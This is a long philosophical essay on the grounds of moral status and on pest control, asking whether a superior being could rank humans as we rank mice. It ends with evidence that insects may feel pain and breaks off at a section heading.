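Warren finds Regan's idea of inherent value mysterious because he mostly says what it is not. If inherent value is independent of the value of a being's experiences, it is unclear why having certain kinds of experience should show that a being has it. All sentient creatures, including those with no memory or foresight, have lives that can go better or worse for them, so Regan could not use that fact to set subjects-of-a-life apart.

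Warren's more serious objection is that Regan needs a sharp line where there probably isn't one. Self-awareness and foresight seem to come in degrees, but Regan holds that inherent value doesn't, so on his view a spider has either the same right to life as a person or none. Regan would give unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. Warren replies that in many climates people can hardly live without killing mosquitoes and cockroaches, and that not everyone can afford to hire someone to sweep ants off the path. She would give all sentient animals rights, but of varying strength.

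### Rational agency

Kant thought we can have duties only to rational beings, because a duty is a constraint that someone's will places on us, and an animal has no will of the right kind. Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, quotes Kant as saying that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does not fail in any duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge". The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard's lecture *Fellow Creatures* includes Kant's story of the first man to tell a sheep that nature had given it the pelt for his use. The man took the pelt and no longer thought of animals as fellow creatures.

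But Kant's indirect duties require more than these passages suggest. *Respect Beyond Persons* (Mordacci, 2021) quotes Kant's objection to agonising experiments done for mere speculation when people could reach the same end without them. Kant also thought we should show gratitude to an old horse or dog "as if they were members of the household". He thought that tormenting an animal demeans the tormentor, apart from any bad habits it may teach him. So on Kant's view, a householder may kill a rat but must not be cruel to it.

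Poison is an awkward case for this view. A poisoned rat suffers for days but usually dies out of sight, so poisoning it would probably harden the householder less than drowning it in a bucket, which takes minutes. Kant could say that knowingly causing such a death demeans the householder even if he never sees it, but that is hard to explain if the rat's suffering doesn't matter in itself. Mordacci adds that the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people is far from proven.

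Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that Kant's view also has troubling implications for humans. If our rationality is an end in itself and our animal nature is not, then we too have only indirect moral status in much of what we do. Suppose someone gives you a toothache that leaves your reasoning intact. You would surely complain that it hurts, and a rat could have the same complaint.

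Kantian ethics has "struggled terribly" to include animals, according to Birch's *The place of animals in Kantian ethics* (2019). Korsgaard has made the best-known attempt. Her argument, in outline, starts from what people do whenever they choose something. Suppose you go indoors to get warm. You treat warmth as worth having, and you would object if someone locked you out for fun. Warmth is valuable only because it is good for you, so in pursuing it you assume that what is good for you matters, or in Kant's phrase, that you are an end in yourself. Warmth is good for you because you are an animal that can feel the cold, not because you can reason. A rat is also such an animal, so by your own assumption, what is good for the rat matters too.

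In a review of Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures*, Sebo (2019) summarizes her conclusion that anyone who values anything must value all sentient beings as ends. A rat can't make moral laws, but the laws people make can still protect it. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, accepts that this gives animals much more extensive claims on us than most people think.

The step from "my good matters to me" to "my good matters" is the most open to doubt. An egoist could agree that warmth matters both to the rat and to himself, yet see no reason why either should care about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists critics of Korsgaard's original version of the argument, which was about the value of rational beings. But a Kantian can't easily use this objection to exclude only rats, because if the step fails for rats, it fails for other people too.

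### Striving and being alive

In *Frontiers of Justice*, and later in *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum argues that each kind of animal has a characteristic way of living, and that people can do an animal an injustice when they block its efforts to live that way. A rat needs chances to explore, build nests and live with other rats. If it is sedated and kept in a small box, something has gone wrong with its life even if it feels no pain. Nussbaum's capabilities approach explains this better than a theory that looks only at pain. She also requires sentience, so a tree has no claim to justice even though it grows towards the light.

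Rats are an awkward case for Nussbaum's approach, as the title of Delon's essay, *The Rat Problem for the Capabilities Approach*, suggests. City rats characteristically live in our buildings and eat our food, and cats characteristically kill mice. If every characteristic activity deserved protection, we would have to tolerate the rats and let the cats kill mice. Nussbaum doesn't accept everything that an animal does by nature. She approves of a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope to wrestle with instead of a live gazelle. We therefore need a further reason to protect some activities and not others, and usually it is that the unprotected ones harm someone else.

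The American philosopher Paul Taylor does not require sentience for moral status. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he argues that every living thing has a good of its own, which others can promote or damage. A drought is bad for an oak whether or not the oak feels anything. Taylor gives all living things equal inherent worth, so a rat or a mould has as much as a human. He allows people to destroy dangerous organisms in self-defence, and he offers principles for settling other conflicts.

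These principles have to settle many conflicts, because a person can't eat or take antibiotics without killing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Taylor can't justify them by saying that one organism matters more than another, since he thinks they all matter equally. It is also unclear why a good that nobody experiences should matter for the organism's own sake. Korsgaard feels some of the attraction of the idea that it does. Mordacci quotes her saying that a drooping plant seems to give us a reason to water it, and that a sapling growing out of sheer rock makes us want to cheer it on. But she doesn't give plants moral status, because she thinks the good of a conscious being with a self is special. I think she is right. If someone cuts down an oak, it is easy to explain what the owls and the people who liked it have lost, but difficult to say what the oak has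 lost that could matter to it.

### Species, and the humans who overlap with animals

Most people who poison rats would probably say, more simply, that humans count because they are human. On this view, a newborn baby counts fully and the rat's pain need not count at all.

*Moral Status* argues that being *Homo sapiens* isn't enough for moral status, because it is only a matter of ancestry. If it were enough, human corpses would have moral status. The chapter also argues that choosing species as the relevant category is arbitrary, since every human is also a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate. If being a mammal were enough, rats would have moral status too.

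People who defend the human line therefore tend to name something valuable that humans can do, such as reasoning about right and wrong. Call this capacity C. The trouble is that humans and animals overlap in their capacities, and the difficulty goes like this:

1. Only beings with C have strong moral protection.
2. Some humans do not have C.
3. So those humans do not have strong moral protection.

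The humans in step 2 include newborn babies and some people with very severe cognitive disabilities. Hardly anyone accepts step 3, so most people have to give up step 1. If a being can have strong protection without C, a rat's lack of C is not enough to exclude it. Philosophers often call this the argument from marginal cases, and the *Study Guide* to Singer's *Animal Liberation* on utilitarianism.net traces it to Bentham's comparison between a baby and a horse. "Species overlap" is a better name, because people don't want to be called marginal cases.

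Some critics think that even making the comparison misunderstands human dignity. But the argument implies that disabled people matter less only if one insists on step 1. The utilitarian R. G. Frey came close to doing so when he held that the value of a life depends on its quality, and that a severely impaired human life can be worth much less than a normal adult's. Regan answered that Frey had confused how well a life is going with the value of the individual living it. Someone in constant pain has a worse life than other people, but that is no reason to give her less respect.

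Some other feature, D, might protect the humans who lack C but still exclude the rat. The argument may therefore not force a choice between these humans losing protection and some animals gaining it, though it is sometimes put that way. To be useful, D would have to cover the right humans and plausibly matter in itself. Philosophers have proposed at least three candidates.

### Potential, kinds and families

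A healthy baby, unlike a rat, will learn to reason, and this may well be part of why killing the baby is worse. But this potential doesn't explain the moral status of a baby who will die of a disease next week, or of a person whose cognitive disability is severe and permanent. Early fetuses also have the potential to reason, yet many people don't think they have full moral status.

Having the potential for a status doesn't normally give someone that status now. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that we treat musically gifted children differently because of their potential, for example by paying for extra lessons. But the lessons are meant to help the child become a musician, and don't show that she already has a musician's entitlements.

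Hurting a baby is no less bad if the baby is certain to die tomorrow. So the baby's pain evidently matters for some reason other than its future, and that reason could also apply to a rat's pain.

A second suggestion is to judge individuals by what is normal for their kind. The philosopher Stanley Benn held that a human with a severe cognitive disability belongs to a rational species and should be treated accordingly. Mordacci quotes a related point from Korsgaard, that a creature is more than a collection of properties. It is a functional unity, alive "in the particular way that is characteristic of his kind". A human who can't speak has lost or missed out on something in a way that a rat has not.

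This account explains well what it is to be disabled, but it doesn't show that belonging to a kind gives anyone moral status. Jeff McMahan tests the idea with an example about Superchimps, chimpanzees that someone has made much more intelligent. If Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimps, the norm for the species would change. On this view, the ordinary chimps would then gain moral status, although nothing about them had changed. If the Superchimps later became a separate species, the ordinary chimps would lose that status again. It is hard to believe that a chimp's moral status could depend on such changes in other chimps.

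This idea doesn't seem to be what moves most people, either. Singer cites the *Humans first* study by Caviola and colleagues, in which 66 per cent of participants chose to help a human over a chimpanzee even when told that the chimpanzee had more advanced mental abilities. What was typical of each species made no significant difference to their choices. As Singer says, this doesn't refute the moral claim that what is typical of a species should make a difference.

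The third candidate is a special relationship. Eva Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. Others appeal to our shared membership in the human community. These ties create duties. A father who neglects his baby wrongs her in a way that a stranger on another continent does not.

Suppose an intelligent Martian finds a human baby alone in a field. The Martian is not related to the baby and does not share a community with it. Most of us would still think the Martian had a strong reason not to kill the baby. A special relationship can't provide that reason, because moral status is supposed to give reasons to everyone, including those who have no such relationship.

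According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson holds that a being can have rights only against those with whom it is capable of mutual accommodation. A rat may be unable to reach any accommodation with most humans but able to do so with someone who loves rats. It might therefore gain a right not to be killed by the rat lover but have no such right against the pest controller next door. This fits how people actually treat rats, but the rat would lose the same life whichever of them killed it.

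Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum (2014) propose, more carefully, that being able to take part in an incomplete version of reasoning, guided by a carer, can raise a being's moral status. A beginner who picks out notes on a piano is doing an incomplete version of what a pianist does. Similarly, a baby who takes turns smiling with its mother is doing an incomplete version of following a rule, because the mother is guiding it towards reasoning. Many people who will never reason fully can also take part in such activities, and it makes sense for their carers to keep reasoning as a standard. It makes no sense for a dog's carer to do so, because a dog can flourish without reasoning. This proposal covers more humans than an appeal to potential does, and the relevant capacity belongs to the individual. Jaworska and Tannenbaum claim only that it raises a baby's status above a dog's, and leave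 open whether it is enough for full status.

These proposals try to explain why humans have more protection than rats. Even if one succeeds, that wouldn't show that rats have none. A baby's pain matters regardless of the baby's potential, species or relationship with its mother, and the simplest explanation is that pain matters to whoever feels it. So the argument from species overlap supports giving rats some protection against pain, though it doesn't establish that they have a right to life equal to ours. The claim about pain matters more to someone choosing between a snap trap and anticoagulants.

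### Status as a social relation

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who developed their views mainly in writing about robots, think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes a being count morally. They argue that we can't observe another being's consciousness directly and that people have changed their minds many times about who counts. Coeckelbergh (2010) proposed that we look instead at how a being appears to us and at our social relations with it. On this account, a pet rat that a family has named would count for more than a rat they only hear in the cellar.

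This account is hard to fault as a description, since people rarely test for sentience before deciding whom to care about. The obvious objection is that it makes moral status depend on the observer's attitudes, and so leads to relativism. If enslaved people did not appear to their owners to count, it seems to follow that they did not count until those attitudes changed. It is better to say that they always had moral status and that their owners refused to recognise it. The history of changing attitudes is compatible with this, since people can be wrong about moral status.

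Gunkel replies that moral standards can vary without everything being permitted. But he still needs a way to tell better relations from worse ones, and some sympathetic critics have tried to find one in the work of Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault. Both thought that power exists only where the other party has some possibility of resisting. When one side destroys that possibility, the relation becomes one of violence instead of power. An owner who keeps a slave in chains is then doing violence to him, even if local custom accepts it. This gives the relational view a standard that doesn't depend on how the slave appears to his owner.

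If violence means doing something to a being that it cannot resist, then trapping a rat on a glue board looks like violence, but so does a vet's grip on a struggling cat. A stone cannot resist a hammer either, though nobody thinks that breaking a stone does violence to it. The natural explanation is that the rat was trying to get away and the stone was not. But this explanation depends on something the rat itself does, which is the sort of individual property that the relational view was meant to replace.

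A being's relationship to us probably affects what we owe it more than whether we owe it anything. Someone who takes in a rat as a pet has to feed it, but has no such duty to the rats in the sewer. If moral status itself depended on relationships, people could escape their duties to an animal by keeping it at a distance, since the more powerful party usually decides how close the relationship will be.

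### Does any of these grounds follow power?

Any theory that bases moral status on intelligence will tend to favour the powerful, because intelligence is a source of power. Human intelligence, for example, produced the traps and poisons that give a householder power over a rat. But such a theory doesn't count power itself as a reason for higher status. For Kant, a prisoner has the same dignity as his jailer. Strength is also irrelevant in theories based on sentience or life, so an elephant's greater strength doesn't make it matter more than a child.

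Power may influence which theory people find convincing. Singer thinks racist and sexist ideologies won acceptance only because they suited a dominant group, and that humans' opinion of animals is similar. Humans chose reason and language, which they are good at, as the marks of importance. Like other debunking arguments, this one can weaken the case for these criteria without refuting them. In a passage reprinted in End of Speciesism's *Animal equality and speciesism*, Singer also asks why greater intelligence should entitle humans to exploit animals when it does not entitle one human to use another.

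Warren ties moral status more directly to the ability to cause trouble. She thinks reason matters partly because it lets people settle their quarrels without violence, and partly because it makes them more dangerous than wolves. She calls recognising other people as equals "the price we must each pay" for being recognised ourselves. We can't make this bargain with rats, and she quotes the remark that when they invade our houses, we cannot hope to persuade them of the injustice they do us.

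This would explain why people need strong rights against one another, but it has the same weakness as the argument from mutual advantage, because babies can't make the bargain either. Warren says we protect babies because we care about them and because everyone has been one. Those reasons are mostly about us, and not obviously about the baby's own sake. Her view protects rats more than it first appears to. They still have rights because they are sentient, and she thinks people must always try to solve the problem without harming them.

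Mordacci is the clearest exception, because he writes that "status reflects power". For him, respect means recognising that something else has an independent power, as we do when we face a tiger. Autonomy is the highest of these powers, but the ability to stay alive is also one, and even a volcano has a kind of power that deserves respect. His conclusions are much gentler than those of the Athenians at Melos. He says having power over animals does not always justify using it, and people may treat them as mere means only where protecting human autonomy requires it.

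These conclusions are difficult to derive from power alone. A newborn baby can hardly oppose anyone, and a volcano can destroy a city, but we owe the baby much more than the volcano. Mordacci says that an animal's life is an end in itself for that animal. That is a good reason to be careful with a rat, and it would be just as good if the rat had no power.

The table shows whether a being has moral status for its own sake under each view. "If sentient" means the answer depends on whether the being can feel anything, which is still uncertain for ants.

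| Ground | Rat | Ant | Infant | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Bentham, Singer) | Yes | If sentient | Yes | No |
| Being the subject of a life (Regan) | Yes, if adult; otherwise benefit of the doubt | Doubtful | Benefit of the doubt | Not on this ground |
| Rational agency (Kant) | No, indirect duties only | No | Kant says yes, though it cannot yet reason | No |
| Having a good that one can experience (Korsgaard) | Yes | If sentient | Yes | No |
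| Striving and capabilities (Nussbaum) | Yes | If sentient | Yes | No |
| Being alive (Taylor) | Yes, equally | Yes, equally | Yes, equally | Yes, equally |
| Membership of the human species | Not on this ground | Not on this ground | Yes | Not on this ground |
| Social relations (Coeckelbergh, Gunkel) | A pet, yes; a pest, hardly | Rarely | Yes, where people accept it as one of them | Only if people treat it as special |
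| Independent power (Mordacci) | Yes, below humans | Yes, below humans | Yes, as a human | Yes, below humans |

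## If greater abilities give higher status, could superior beings treat humans as pests?

Humans can reason, plan and remember far better than mice can, and many people think this is why humans matter more. If they are right, a being as far above us in these abilities as we are above mice might matter more than we do. It might then be entitled to treat us roughly as we treat mice.

### Kagan's hierarchy

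The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He calls the rival view "unitarianism" in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* (2018), an overview of the book. Unitarians such as Singer hold that there is only one moral status, so similar interests count equally whoever has them. Kagan agrees that animals count for their own sake, but he thinks people count for more, and some animals for more than others.

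Kagan's argument has two premises: the features that make a being count come in degrees, and, unless something prevents it, a being with more of them should count for more. These features are psychological capacities. According to *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024), Kagan includes the capacities an individual has now, those it might come to have, and those it could have had. This lets him rank humans with severe cognitive disabilities above animals with similar minds.

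A unitarian can still save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, because the person has more to lose. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) explain in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* that this includes deeper relationships and greater knowledge. According to Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, the philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends this view and calls it the "interests model". Kagan goes further and is inclined to say that it would still be better to help the person even if a person and an animal had exactly the same amount of well-being at stake.

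In the earlier formula, B > wH, the interests model lowers H for the mouse, and Kagan also lowers w. The two reductions multiply. Suppose a person loses 100 times as much by dying as a mouse does. A unitarian who added up losses would count the deaths of 100 mice as equal to one person's. If each unit of a mouse's loss also counts for only a hundredth as much, the deaths of 10,000 mice would equal one person's.

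Kagan doesn't expect people to work out a separate status for every animal, because they would misjudge animals' minds too often. He thinks workable rules would have perhaps half a dozen levels, each covering a broad group of species, with exceptions for individuals that are obviously unusual. If a golden retriever began writing poetry and discussing its plans for next summer, we should give it the same status as ourselves. A smaller improvement might not change an animal's level. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) mentions genetically modified mice that remember better than ordinary mice and live up to 65 per cent longer. Kagan's two premises suggest that these mice count for slightly more, but his practical rules would probably leave them on the same level as other mice.

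Kagan doesn't mean to excuse the way people treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

### What unitarians say in reply

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about distribution. Many people believe it matters more to help those who are worse off. Mice generally have much less well-being than people. If their claims count as much as ours, Kagan argues, we would have to devote almost all our efforts to improving the lives of mice and other animals. He finds this absurd and avoids it by giving animals a lower status.

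Crummett replies that Kagan's own view also has implausible implications for distribution, and that a unitarian could make the same repairs Kagan would need. Brouwer and van der Deijl also deny that unitarianism is too demanding. A simpler way to limit what we must do for mice is to limit how much anyone must give up for others. Parents who spend their savings on their own children instead of on famine relief may accept such a limit without thinking that starving strangers count for less. A unitarian can apply the same limit to helping mice and still object to killing them slowly.

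Kagan's example of equal stakes is harder to answer, because it directly tests whether w should be lower for the animal. But it's hard to imagine a person and a mouse with exactly the same stakes, and anyone who tries may still assume that the person would lose more. Suppose instead that you and a far more intelligent being have equally bad toothaches, and there is one painkiller. If higher abilities make a being's pain matter more, the more intelligent being should get it. This is much less obvious than the claim that a person should come before a mouse, although the reasoning is the same.

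Philosophers also disagree about what the scale measures. Kagan thinks that agency, meaning having preferences and acting on them, is enough for a being to count, even if it feels nothing. He would include HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that if preferences are only patterns of behaviour, a thermostat has preferences too. Kagan told them that he would require more complex behaviour than a thermostat's, but they doubt that anyone can draw a principled line. If Kagan is right, a being that felt nothing could have a higher status than we do, whereas it would have none if sentience is necessary for moral status.

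### Turning the ratio round

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, states that if one being deserves more consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. Anyone who says that mental ability is the relevant difference between humans and mice has to allow that beings with greater mental ability than ours could deserve more consideration than we do.

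Suppose status rises in proportion to ability, so that a mouse has a status of 1, a human 100 and some superior being 10,000. These figures are invented, and only the ratios matter. A human may then count a mouse's pain at 1/100 of a similar pain of their own, and the superior being may discount a human's pain by the same factor.

A superior being might choose between two ways of removing people from its property, with the same benefits and harms as the householder's two traps (10 and 40 for the slow one, 9 and 8 for the quick one). If it weights harms to us at w = 0.01, the slow method scores 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 and the quick one 9 − 0.08 = 8.92, so it should kill us slowly because that is a little cheaper.

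A hierarchy might justify a superior being in discounting our interests heavily, but not in being indifferent to them, because this reasoning never reduces w to zero, however large the gap in ability. If both methods had the same benefit, the being would have to choose the quick one, and it would have no excuse for harming us when it gained nothing. Many people treat mice worse than this standard allows.

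Unitarianism doesn't protect us completely either. Suppose the superior being counts our pain equally with its own, but its mind is so rich that each benefit is worth 100 times as much to it. The slow method now scores 1,000 − 40 = 960 and the quick one 900 − 8 = 892, so the slow method is again the better choice. Multiplying B by 100 has the same effect on the choice as dividing w by 100, but a unitarian has to show that the being gains that much. It's hard to see why a richer mind would get 100 times as much out of saving a little money on pest control, though it may well get more out of music or friendship. Regan's theory protects us better than either view, since under it no benefit to others could justify intentionally harming us.

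Rules that avoid numbers can also be turned against humans. Sencerz's *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals* develops a principle of Donald VanDeVeer's based on both the importance of the interests and the mental capacities of those who have them. Among other things, it allows people to sacrifice an animal's basic interest, such as staying alive, for a serious human interest, if the animal has substantially lower capacities. A serious interest is an interest in something one could live without, but only with real difficulty. VanDeVeer's examples include a lonely child's interest in having a pet. By the same principle, a superior being could sacrifice a human life for something that mattered to its own child about as much as a pet matters to a lonely human child.

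Sencerz's examples also show what protection we would have. He thinks people may destroy an ant colony to build a hospital, but not because they are too lazy to walk round it. If a pack of wolves lived on the site, he says, the builders should move them instead of killing them, since wolves have more sophisticated minds than ants and would be fairly easy to rehome. A superior being that followed this advice might clear a town to build its hospital, but it would have to look for a new home for the residents.

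### A line with humans above it

One argument for protecting humans is that moral status stops rising once a being is a person. For the American philosopher Allen Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account. Agar (2012) reports in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan thinks reasoning better makes no difference to a being's status once it has reached this threshold. On this view, a superior being would be a very clever person with the same status as other people.

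In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) discuss a threshold proposed by Rawls, who counted anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good as a full and equal member of society. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could in principle have both without being able to feel, and that it would share our moral status, though we might owe it different things.

It is hard to explain why the threshold for full moral status should be just low enough for humans to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a being that can recognise only one value, and only on rare occasions. Its mind may differ very little from that of a being that has preferences but can't judge anything to be valuable. Yet if the capacity to value gives full moral status, the first being has full status and the second has much less. A defender of the threshold can say that even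 a poor grasp of value is an important achievement, or can reduce the gap by giving lesser statuses to beings with simpler capacities. Kagan asks why small differences in ability should matter everywhere except in the range where humans happen to be. A threshold that humans set just below themselves deserves some suspicion, since a superior being could just as easily set one above us.

Buchanan's best answer is that accountability differs in kind from the abilities that mice have. If a superior being cleared our town, we could ask it why, understand its answer and point out that it had broken a promise. Even a clever mouse can do none of this. That gives us a reason to draw the line at accountability that doesn't depend on flattering humans. But it explains why a being must justify itself to us, not why our toothaches should matter more than a mouse's, so it supports a threshold for certain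 rights much better than one for the weight of pain. It also leaves the familiar problem of babies, who can't hold anyone to account.

Agar accepts that personhood is a threshold but denies that it is the highest one. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability but are all in the same class, though a big enough improvement would move them up. All humans might similarly be in the intermediate class, which would make them equal to one another but wouldn't protect them from beings in the class above.

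Buchanan doubts that there is a moral status higher than that of persons, because nobody can say what would qualify a being for it. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if higher status depends on a form of reasoning we lack, we can't properly understand that reasoning without being able to do it. He also argues by induction that there are probably further levels, since we already know of three (those of rocks, sentient animals and persons) and there is a vast range of possible minds beyond ours. Three cases are weak evidence, particularly since rocks have no moral status at all. And a unitarian, who denies that persons rank above other sentient animals, won't accept that there is a series to extend.

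Agar also thinks we should defer to sincere beings that reason better than we do, much as a student who can't see why 0.999… equals 1 should believe a mathematician. But a superior being would have a good deal to gain from ranking itself above us, while the mathematician has nothing to gain from the answer. Sincerity may not be enough to guard against self-interest, since the farm clients who gave rats' welfare 1 out of 10 may have been sincere too.

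Kagan prefers a view with several levels of moral status to one with a single threshold at personhood. All ordinary adults would share a level, because rules for creatures with our limited judgment can't use very fine distinctions. This explains why humans should treat one another as equals, but it depends on the limits of whoever is applying the rules. If a superior being could measure our minds as easily as we measure height, it would have less reason to put all humans on one level, and it might discount some of us more than others.

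### A ceiling, or accepting the result

Status might also rise more and more slowly as abilities grow, without ever passing a certain limit. Agar argues that there is no limit to how good a being could be at practical reasoning, but this doesn't rule out a limit on status. He compares practical reasoning to mathematics, where there is always more to discover, and contrasts it with English, which somebody could in principle know perfectly.

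The table compares these possibilities. In each row, humans have 100 times the ability of mice, and the superior being has 100 times the ability of humans. The last two rows use an invented formula in which a being with ability c has status c/(c + 1), so status never reaches 1. Humans have c = 9 in the first of these rows and c = 0.09 in the second.

| How status depends on ability | Weight of a mouse's pain to a human | Weight of a human's pain to the superior being |
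|---|---|---|
| Not at all (unitarianism) | 1 | 1 |
| Rises in proportion to ability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rises in proportion, but stops at personhood | 0.01 | 1 |
| Levels off, with humans near the limit | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Levels off, with humans far below it | 0.01 | 0.09 |

So a ceiling on moral status protects us only if we are close to it, and nobody seems to have a good argument that we are. If mice could reason, they might also hope that they were close to it.

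McMahan, like Agar, thinks that beings could rank above us, and he calls them "supra-persons". He points out that most people don't treat persons as absolutely inviolable. Agar gives the example of sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear power plant to prevent a disaster that would destroy a town. So a supra-person could have stronger protection against being sacrificed than we do. Even if saving 1,000 innocent people is enough to justify killing one, it might not be enough to justify killing a supra-person.

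Agar fears that superior beings could sacrifice us even outside rare emergencies. Humans experiment on monkeys to find better treatments for human diseases, but they don't allow lethal experiments on unwilling people, however useful the results would be. One possible explanation is that people are protected because they can reason, in which case they would remain protected even if supra-persons came along. Another is that people are protected because they have the highest status of anyone involved, which would no longer be true if supra-persons existed. Agar prefers the second explanation because humans already sacrifice beings of lower status for their own benefit. But this practice supports his explanation only if it is morally right, so someone who thinks experiments on monkeys are wrong has no reason to accept his argument.

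Kagan accepts that superior beings could have a higher status than ours, though he finds the idea humbling. Sencerz mentions theologians who hold a much stronger view, that God has no duties to us and may do whatever he wishes with us. Kagan's superior beings would have less freedom, because humans would still count. But accepting his view means telling people that a superior being did them no wrong when it rightly sacrificed them for its own benefit.

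Agar accepts this conclusion but treats it as a reason not to create such beings. If people made them by enhancing human minds, unenhanced people could object to the decision to create them, even if they could not object to how the new beings then treated them. He doubts that the benefits would make up for the harm, and compares unenhanced people to a monkey whose species helped researchers find a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but who would not receive it until all the human patients had. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that higher status is possible, but replies that creating such beings need not be wrong. Agar's advice also does not help if superior beings already exist elsewhere.

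### Treating inferiors as you would want a superior to treat you

The Roman philosopher Seneca based a moral rule on this reversal in a letter about slaves to his friend Lucilius, written in about AD 64. He advised, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He added that whenever a master thinks of how much he may do to a slave, he should remember that a master of his own could do as much to him.

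Seneca expects someone to object, "But I have no master." He replies that the objector may still get one, and lists famous people who became slaves late in life, including Croesus and, by tradition, Plato. Callistus had been a slave whose master put him up for sale, and Seneca later saw that same master standing outside Callistus's door while other visitors went in.

The mathematician I. J. Good apparently proposed a similar rule for beings of unequal ability. The novelist Vernor Vinge called it Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" in a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence, though he could no longer find where Good had written it. Vinge liked the idea but said most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

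Seneca's appeal to changing fortunes gives a Roman master a selfish reason to be kind to his slaves, much like the reason the Melians gave Athens for sparing them. A householder who is sure that no superior being will appear has no such reason to spare a mouse. Even if a superior being did appear, it might not care how he had treated mice.

Seneca also gives a reason that doesn't depend on luck. He says a slave comes from the same stock as his master, and breathes, lives and dies as he does. Much of this is also true of a mouse, but Seneca doesn't extend his advice to animals. He praises Lucilius for correcting his slaves with words, and says only dumb animals need the whip.

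The rule can similarly serve as a test of principles, whether or not the superior being exists. *Golden Rule introduction* explains the ordinary golden rule by saying that other people have interests comparable to mine, so I should give them comparable consideration. Suppose the householder imagines a superior being about to put him on a giant glue board. If he would object that it hurts, that reason also applies to the mouse, but an objection that he has plans for next year and can understand a promise does not. He may then hold that killing him is worse than killing the mouse, but he still has no reason to ignore the mouse's pain.

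But what the householder would want is not a reliable guide. A burglar wants the judge to let him go, but that doesn't show that the judge should. *Golden Rule introduction* notes that people's wishes about how others treat them don't always match their considered judgment. The householder should instead ask what treatment he could reasonably object to. He might accept that a superior being could move him to make room for a hospital, and perhaps even that it could kill him to prevent a much greater disaster. He could still expect it to look for another way first, and to kill him quickly if it had to. Applied to mice, this standard would rule out a slow poison where a good snap trap would work, but not all killing. He also has to consider what matters to a mouse, since it can't use an explanation or a right to appeal.

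Someone who believes in a strict hierarchy can pass this test without changing how he treats mice. He can say, without inconsistency, that a being as far above him as he is above a mouse would be right to discount his pain a hundredfold. But if he buys a slow trap because it is a little cheaper, he has to agree that the superior being could rightly use one on him for the same reason.

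## What is owed to beings that may or may not be able to suffer?

Hardly anyone doubts that a mouse stuck to a glue board suffers, but biologists haven't settled whether ants suffer when someone sprays their nest. If only sentient beings have moral status, anyone who sprays a nest will harm either thousands of beings that matter or none, and can't find out which.

People also kill far more insects than rodents. Gibbons, Crump and Chittka report in *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* (2022) that people kill at least a trillion insects a year for food and animal feed, compared with about 79 billion farmed mammals and birds. Insecticides probably kill many more. Abraham Rowe estimated in 2020, for the research group Rethink Priorities, that agricultural pesticides kill between 100 trillion and 10 quadrillion insects a year. Nobody counts these deaths, so any estimate depends on guesses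 about how many insects live on treated land and how many of them the chemicals kill. Rowe's highest figure is a hundred times his lowest, and the true number could lie outside that range.

### Looking for pain in an insect

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without pain. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, gives the example of people with a completely severed spinal cord. An electric shock to the foot still makes the ankle bend, but the person feels nothing. An insect that jerks away from a flame may also feel nothing.

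Since insects can't report what they feel, researchers look for signs that make pain more or less likely. The philosopher Jonathan Birch and four colleagues drew up an influential list in 2021, in a report to the British government on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, apply its eight criteria to insects:

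1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those parts.
4. Painkillers, similar drugs or chemicals from its own body change how it responds to harm.
5. It trades harm off against reward.
6. It protects an injury flexibly, for example by cleaning or guarding the exact spot.
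7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond simple association.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers.

The team reviewed more than 300 studies and concluded that adult flies and cockroaches meet six of the eight criteria, and adult bees, wasps and ants meet four. The other criteria have not been shown to be met, mostly because of a lack of research. The team found no adult insect that had convincingly failed a test for any of the eight. In one study, injured honeybees did not take more morphine than healthy ones, but insects have no opioid receptors, so morphine may have no effect on them.

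Scoring well on the criteria doesn't prove that an animal feels anything. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, point out that unconscious humans meet the first four criteria, as many as ants do. Rats without the upper parts of their brains still protect themselves flexibly.

### Bees, flies and ants

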